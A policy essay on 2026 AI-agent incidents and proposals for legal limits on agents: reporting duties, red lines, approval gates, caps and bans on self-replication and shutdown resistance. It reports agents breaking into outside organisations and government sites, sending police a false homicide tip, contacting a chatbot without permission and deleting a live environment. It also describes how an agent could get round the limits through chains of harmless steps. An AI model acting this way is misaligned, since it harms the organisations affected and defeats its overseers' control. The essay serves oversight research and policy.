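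On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that the company had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April. In October, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that Anthropic's models had also tried to get into government sites and that one had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

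The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let its coding agent, Kiro, change a live system during routine work in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt the environment, and one customer-facing service was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer had broader access than intended, and said that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. Even on Amazon's account, Kiro could delete a live environment because its permissions were too broad, the danger the Five Eyes agencies warn about.

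### Whether anyone committed a crime

Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, but the offence usually requires a person who knew the access was unauthorised. Prosecutors cannot charge software, and OpenAI says it did not intend its agent to enter the Medicare portal.

Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in September that the breach raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. By November, the federal police had opened no investigation, on the grounds that nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article says the breach broke no current law. That may be right, but the police gave a procedural reason and did not rule on the point. The government, as the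 victim, could have made a report.

A government review has recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence. A company could be guilty if a model it developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Prosecutors would not need to prove knowledge or find an employee who intended the break-in, but they would have to prove what reasonable steps were, which is difficult in a field without settled standards.

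Computer misuse law would hardly apply to the damage Kiro caused, because Amazon's engineers had given the agent access and the damaged system was Amazon's own. Customers who lost the service would have to seek a remedy under their contracts.

### Whether anyone had to report it

OpenAI and Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches. They acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to report them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September had similarly stated that the incident had no regulatory implications, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. California's reporting law was already in force, but it counts a loss of control only if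 someone dies or is injured.

The Australian documents also show that a duty to report would solve only part of the problem, because a reporting law would have to specify who must receive the report as well as when. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but took another four weeks to send the email, which went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's staff did not see it until the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until 19 September.

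At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company should have informed those affected much sooner. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he promised immediate notification in future and a review of agent tests going back to November 2025, both of which are again voluntary commitments.

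On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review but did not publish the report. It plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties on companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described reporting as mandatory, but the recommendation is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Parliament will not receive the bill until 2027, so in December 2026 an AI company in OpenAI's position would still have no such reporting duty.

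### Consumer protection and the American inquiries

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has relied on a much older law that lets it sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. It has used this power against businesses that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, which legally require them to produce documents. PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports that the subpoenas cover security incidents, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath, according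 to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

At that stage the FTC was collecting evidence and had not accused either company of breaking the law. Consumer protection law also fits poorly, because Hugging Face and Services Australia were not customers who had bought a faulty agent. The FTC would have a clearer case if a company had told customers that its agents were safely contained when it knew they were not. Even then, a first case usually ends in an order to change conduct, and fines follow only if the company breaks the order.

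FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested going further by making developers who instruct agents in security tests liable for any harm from the resulting hacks. This would fit the Hugging Face case well, but it is less clear how it would apply to the Medicare portal case, where the agent's task was to look up statistics.

Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A Senate inquiry can make documents and testimony public and lead to legislation, but it cannot fine a company or order it to stop using an agent.

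### The companies' own pauses

The most direct restrictions on these agents came from the companies. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its models' training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes halting external cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

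OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, covering all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot without permission during training. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents in the summer, when agents probed US government sites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

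Pausing is expensive in a competitive industry, so these decisions are some evidence that companies will act on serious warnings. But no regulator or court ordered the pauses. Each company decided what to stop and what would count as safe enough to resume, and could have carried on without breaking any enforceable commitment.

### What incident reports leave out

By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Its review covered billions of training and test runs. The number of organisations does not give an incident rate, but if each represented one incident and there were two billion runs, the rate would be about one incident in 20 million runs. Across billions of runs, even a failure that rare would affect many organisations.

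However, the calculation could be badly wrong because one run may have affected several organisations, the review was unfinished, and its search could have missed some behaviour. The calculation is also weak evidence about agents that customers use, which have different tasks and safeguards.

Unreported cases are an even larger uncertainty. Services Australia had not noticed the June breach, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. On the same day, Anthropic told the inquiry that it was not aware of any incident involving an Australian government website. That does not establish that none occurred. The known cases emerged only after companies searched their old records, so a company that searches less thoroughly will appear safer.

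Observations of agents in use also leave out prevented harm, as do court and inquiry records. Researchers would need logs of refused and interrupted actions to learn how often spending caps and stop functions work, and companies rarely have to share those logs.

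## Proposed boundaries and how they hold up

Most of the action taken against AI agents in 2026 came after they had broken into someone else's systems. Several groups want to decide in advance what an AI system may not do alone. Some propose outright bans, while others would let an agent do more when the stakes are low or its record is good.

### Red lines and the Pro-Human Declaration

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Charbel Raphaël (2025), in *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, counts ten Nobel laureates among them, along with former Irish president Mary Robinson and former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta. Some signatories, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, worked for companies that the red lines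 would bind. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* also lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* advocates lines that are clear, verifiable and robustly enforced, and that build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, but its text does not name any act to be forbidden. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* gives examples of what the lines might cover. Some are ways people use AI, such as deploying lethal weapons or impersonating a human, and others are things AI does, such as developing chemical weapons or copying itself without human intervention.

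Leaving the list open probably made it easier for so many people to sign. It also left the hardest work to governments, which would have to agree on which acts to list, who enforces the limits and what the penalties are. They will almost certainly miss the deadline. In late November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging countries to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

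A second appeal is more specific. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dates from a meeting in New Orleans in January, and its backers released it on 4 March, as Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, reports. Its main bans on autonomous systems would forbid:

- developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support
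- designing AI systems so that they can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction
- granting AI systems legal personhood.

The declaration also requires that operators be able to shut down powerful systems promptly. Highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control would need independent review before development begins. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties.

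The signatories span American politics, from Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, to Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders also signed. But the signatories agreed only with "the spirit of" the principles, and one of them, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that some liability provisions would need more work before they could become policy.

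These bans would apply when a company designs a system, before anyone uses it. An inspector could test whether a system resists shutdown, but autonomous self-improvement is harder to define. A model would probably be allowed to propose changes to its own training code if an engineer then approved them. But if the engineer approves a thousand changes without reading them, the model is effectively improving itself autonomously.

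### What American voters were asked

The Future of Life Institute also sponsored a poll on the declaration's principles. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February, in which respondents chose between two statements.

Statement A described AI that serves people rather than replacing them. In that vision, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies are accountable for harm. Statement B described fast progress without heavy rules, in which safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Voters preferred A by 80% to 10%. Support for A was 89% among 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 73% among Trump voters.

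On a narrower choice, 77% wanted AI to stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate and able to stop systems when needed, while 11% preferred to give AI more independence for speed and scale. When asked about single principles, 83% agreed that powerful systems should have a shutdown mechanism, 76% agreed with the ban on self-replicating and shutdown-resistant designs, and 69% agreed with the ban on superintelligence, while 9% disagreed with it.

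The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points, far too small to explain such gaps, but the wording may explain part of them. Statement A combines half a dozen popular aims, so a voter who cares only about child safety would probably choose it. The institute's description of the two statements also mentions no drawback to oversight, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding principle when no drawback is mentioned. The poll is fair evidence that American voters dislike the idea of uncontrolled AI, but it does not show whether they would wait an extra week for a loan or a benefit so that a person could check the decision.

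### Permission that depends on risk and record

*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes limits on the contracts an AI agent may make under EU law. One is a statutory list of transactions that agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. The list could cover sales of a company's core assets, changes to its corporate structure, and commitments above a certain value, such as €1 million. German commercial law already restricts human agents in this way, since even one with broad authority cannot sell the whole business or its land.

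They also propose an "authority traffic light". A company would give its agent one of several standard grades of authority and display the grade as a colour for people and as machine-readable data for other software. Their example is Air Canada, whose website chatbot misled a passenger about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Under the proposal, the chatbot could have signalled that it was authorised to sell ordinary tickets but not to grant discounts, and any discount it promised would have been void.

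In that example, the signal would have helped the airline at the passenger's expense, assuming it was clear enough for a bereaved customer to notice. The traffic light shows the other party what an agent can commit its owner to. But the owner chooses the colour, so the scheme does not force anyone to keep a person involved.

The list of forbidden transactions is a firmer limit and depends less on a regulator, because a company can refuse to honour a void contract as soon as it discovers it. The list does little about harmful acts that are not contracts, such as deleting a database. For high-risk uses, Hacker and Holweg would therefore also require a schedule of human oversight, with minimum review intervals and a written record of the results.

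An agent's track record matters more in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a scientific statement with no legal force. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. A companion report on agents recommends choosing the points at which a human decides based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Approval requirements can then be relaxed if the agent proves reliable, so it has to earn wider autonomy. Utah's scheme for prescription renewals already works roughly this way.

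It is hard to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose an office wants 95% confidence that an agent wrongly proposes suspension for fewer than 1 in 1,000 claimants. If reviewers catch every mistake, the office needs about 3,000 reviewed cases in a row with no errors found. If they catch only 60%, a clean record is weaker evidence, and the office needs about 5,000.

Trust also has to be reversible. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes reducing an agent's authority when the evidence for its reliability weakens or no longer applies. New evidence can expand that authority again, but never past a ceiling set by the person or organisation the agent works for. This is especially important for agents that learn while in use, because they may have changed since they were last tested.

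### A model rule

A legislature could combine these ideas with the caps and named duty-holders found in vehicle and trading law. The rule would have six steps.

1. **List the actions.** The organisation lists everything its agent can do to the outside world. Nannini and colleagues consider a similar inventory, which also covers data flows, connected systems and affected people, to be a provider's basic task under the AI Act. A gateway refuses any action that is not on the list.
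2. **Score each action.** Severity is the worst harm the action could plausibly cause. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the effect on the person in time, which is different from correcting a record. Speed is how much harm the agent could do before an overseer reacts.
3. **Assign a limit.** The organisation asks the questions in the table below in order and stops at the first "yes".
4. **Name who is responsible.** The organisation using the agent must classify its actions correctly and provide enough reviewers. The supplier must build gates and caps that the agent cannot bypass.
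5. **Produce evidence.** Before launch, the organisation shows that the caps and the stop function work, and that its reviewers catch enough planted errors.
6. **Enforce the rule.** A sector regulator receives the list and the test results. It can inspect the logs without waiting for a complaint and can suspend the agent at once.

| Question | Limit if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Could the action contribute to mass casualties, prevent people from controlling the agent, or permanently end someone's livelihood, liberty or legal status? | Ban, even with approval |
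| Could it seriously harm someone before anybody could undo the effect? | Approval gate |
| Could many such actions add up to serious harm before an overseer could stop them? | Supervised operation with caps |
| None of these | Free operation with a log |

Speed matters only at the third question. An agent that takes one irreversible action a month still needs approval for it.

The fourth step requires a way to trace each agent to its owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering agents and linking each one to a legal person, with records of who set the agent's scope and who approved each escalated act. Otherwise, nobody may be answerable for an agent whose owner has died, hidden their identity or, if a company, been dissolved.

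For the fifth step, *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends certifying an agent for a particular task. The test would check whether the agent finishes the job, stays within its authorised limits and leaves a record that others can review. Before that, *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) would require a team to justify using an agent at all when simpler software might do.

Companies that break the rule would pay a share of their turnover as a fine. Fines work poorly against public offices because they mostly move money from one public account to another. It would be better if an action that an office took without the required approval had no legal effect, like a void contract, and the office owed the person affected a fixed sum without a lawsuit.

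### The rule in the benefits office

Applied to the imaginary benefits office, the rule gives four different results.

| Action | Why it matters | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Does little harm while the data stay in the office | Free operation, for assigned files only |
| Sending a reminder | One wrong letter is a nuisance, but thousands could go out overnight | Supervised operation, with approved wording and a daily cap |
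| Suspending a payment | The claimant may miss the rent before anyone corrects the mistake | Approval gate; payments continue until a caseworker decides |
| Closing a claim | Permanently ends the income paid under that claim | Ban; a caseworker makes the decision |

Sending a reminder letter also needs approval if a claimant could lose her income by ignoring it. Michigan's software, for example, treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of intentional fraud.

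Before a suspension, the agent may recommend a decision to the caseworker, who may accept it. Before a closure, the agent may collect documents but not recommend anything, so the caseworker has to reach her own conclusion. Experiments on automation bias support this distinction, though a legislature could reasonably require two reviewers to approve closures instead. It might do so if claimants could quickly reopen a closed claim and receive the money they missed.

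### Ways around the rule

An agent can do serious harm through steps that each look harmless. It could read an old address, send a reminder there, record that nobody replied and mark the file "inactive". Ordinary payment software would then stop the payments, even though the agent itself had not suspended them.

The office therefore has to treat an action's automatic consequences as part of the action. If marking a file inactive stops a payment, it needs the same approval as a suspension. Value limits have to cover the total of all commitments as well as each one. If an agent passes parts of a task to other agents, each would receive no more authority than the delegating agent under *Law at the Speed of AI*.

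This only covers sequences that someone has foreseen and that pass through systems the office controls. An agent permitted to read files and write letters could still reveal a claimant's new address to a violent former partner. Requiring letters to use approved wording would reduce that risk, but no list of actions will anticipate every combination, so the law would still need to impose liability for the harm that these limits fail to prevent.

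Organisations may also try to rename what they do. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent's risks often emerge when someone gives it new powers or uses it in a new setting, and may have little to do with its stated purpose. The model rule applies regardless of the stated purpose. Even if the office calls a suspension a "temporary hold", the gateway applies the same limit as it does to any other instruction that stops the money.

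A dishonest office could still score an action as less severe than it is. To prevent this, the regulator could publish the correct limit for common actions and compare the office's logs with its payment records. A payment that stopped without a named approver would be easy to find.

Reviewers who approve everything are a harder problem. Telling them to pay attention will not help much if the agent sends 600 requests a day. The rule could instead limit requests to the number people can properly check. If a careful check takes ten minutes and a caseworker can spend six hours a day on checks, the agent may send her no more than 36 requests a day. Any request she doesn't reach expires, and the claimant keeps getting paid.

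This changes the office's incentives. If a backlog stops payments, managers will want her to click faster, but if payments continue, they have to hire more reviewers or improve the agent. Planted errors would show whether ten minutes is enough. Some reviewers will still miss obvious mistakes, which is a reason to ban the most harmful actions outright rather than rely on approval.

### Cost, delay and useful automation

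Proper review is expensive. To check all 600 requests at ten minutes each, the office would need 17 caseworkers. In the earlier example, a single rushed caseworker lets through 2.4 harmful suspensions a day. If the 16 extra staff caught all of these, each suspension prevented would take nearly seven days of work, or about €1,300 at €200 a day. That may be less than the cost of an eviction, but not every wrongful suspension leads to one.

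People don't have to approve every action, though. Institutions already delegate by approving rules, as *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out, and the paper applies this to agents through a "delegation envelope". In its probabilistic version, an agent may carry out an action *a* alone only if

P(*a* meets all the conditions) ≥ α(*R*(*a*)).

Here *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action, and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. The conditions concern the meaning of the task, the evidence, the procedure and the institution's rules. An office might require a probability of 90% for sending a reminder and 99.9% for changing someone's payment details. At the edge of the envelope the agent must ask, and outside it the agent must escalate or not act.

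The formula is reliable only if the probability is accurate, and an overconfident agent would set it too high. An office would have to compare the agent's estimates with real outcomes before relying on them, and a threshold of 99.9% would require thousands of checked cases. The envelope is therefore better suited to actions that the model rule already leaves to supervised or free operation, where it could save reviewers' time without replacing the gate on suspensions.

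A more serious objection is that restrictions can themselves do harm. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that people should ordinarily be able to use online services through agents they have authorised, and that platforms should have to justify restricting those agents by pointing to concrete or reasonably expected harms.

Suspending someone's income easily passes that test, given what happened in Australia and Michigan. Requiring approval before an agent restores a payment would be much harder to justify, because the delay would hurt the claimant, while a mistaken payment costs the office money it may be able to recover. The two actions should therefore have different limits, even though they use the same button in the payment system.

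In some fields, waiting for a person could lead to deaths. If Waymo's crash figures also apply to other cities and companies, a law requiring a human driver would lead to injuries that automated cars would have avoided. The severity score should therefore include the harm from not acting, and the regulator should have to reconsider each approval gate on a fixed date. An organisation with good evidence could then get a gate removed. Until it has that evidence, a gate is easier to defend where a delay does little harm than where it leaves someone in danger.

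### Competition between states

Governments may refuse to restrict their own industries while rivals press ahead. President Trump said at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron called for the ability to audit AI models independently, but acknowledged that a global race to build the most advanced models was already under way.

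This objection is weak for most of what the model rule covers. A rival state gains no advantage when a benefits office waits for a caseworker, for example. A country can also apply its rule to foreign suppliers that want to sell agents there, as it does with imported cars.

The objection is much stronger for weapons and for developing advanced models, where a state that holds back alone could fall behind and cannot easily check what others are doing. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. Seven countries, including Brazil, had proposed negotiations on a rule book for autonomous weapons but failed to get them.

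Narrow bans may have better prospects where each state would want the limit even if its rivals ignored it. No government benefits from a system that resists its own operators' attempts to shut it down. This shared interest makes cheating less attractive than it would be under a ban on weapons that give one side an advantage. It does not guarantee an agreement, because governments might still tolerate some risk of such resistance to move faster.

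### What existing law already allows

Much of the model rule could begin without a new statute, though other parts need legislation. The benefits office could write the caps, the logs and the stop function into its purchase contract now. A supplier could include approval gates in its instructions, which deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow once Article 26 of the AI Act applies.

| Part of the rule | What existing law allows | What needs new legislation |
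|---|---|---|
| Approval before a suspension | The GDPR requires meaningful human involvement unless an exception applies | A firm requirement in the UK for files without sensitive data, and in much of the United States |
| Stop function and trained overseers | The AI Act will require them for high-risk systems from December 2027 | The same duties for agents outside the high-risk categories |
| Caps on totals and requests | Contracts and suppliers' instructions can set them | Compulsory caps outside fields such as trading |
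| Oversight schedules | The Commission could recommend them in guidance | Binding minimum intervals and tests of reviewers |
| Void actions and fixed compensation | Courts can sometimes award damages or overturn a decision | Automatic remedies without a lawsuit |
| Bans on self-replication and resisting shutdown | The Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk | A general ban, and a treaty if it is to bind other states |

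An office can become the provider of a high-risk agent by changing the agent's purpose, and European legislators would also have to close a gap in the duty to share information with such new providers. According to Hacker and Holweg, negotiators removed the companies that make the underlying models from the Act's duty to cooperate. Hacker and Holweg want to extend the duty to these companies, because an office cannot show that its agent is safe unless the company that trained the model explains how it did so.
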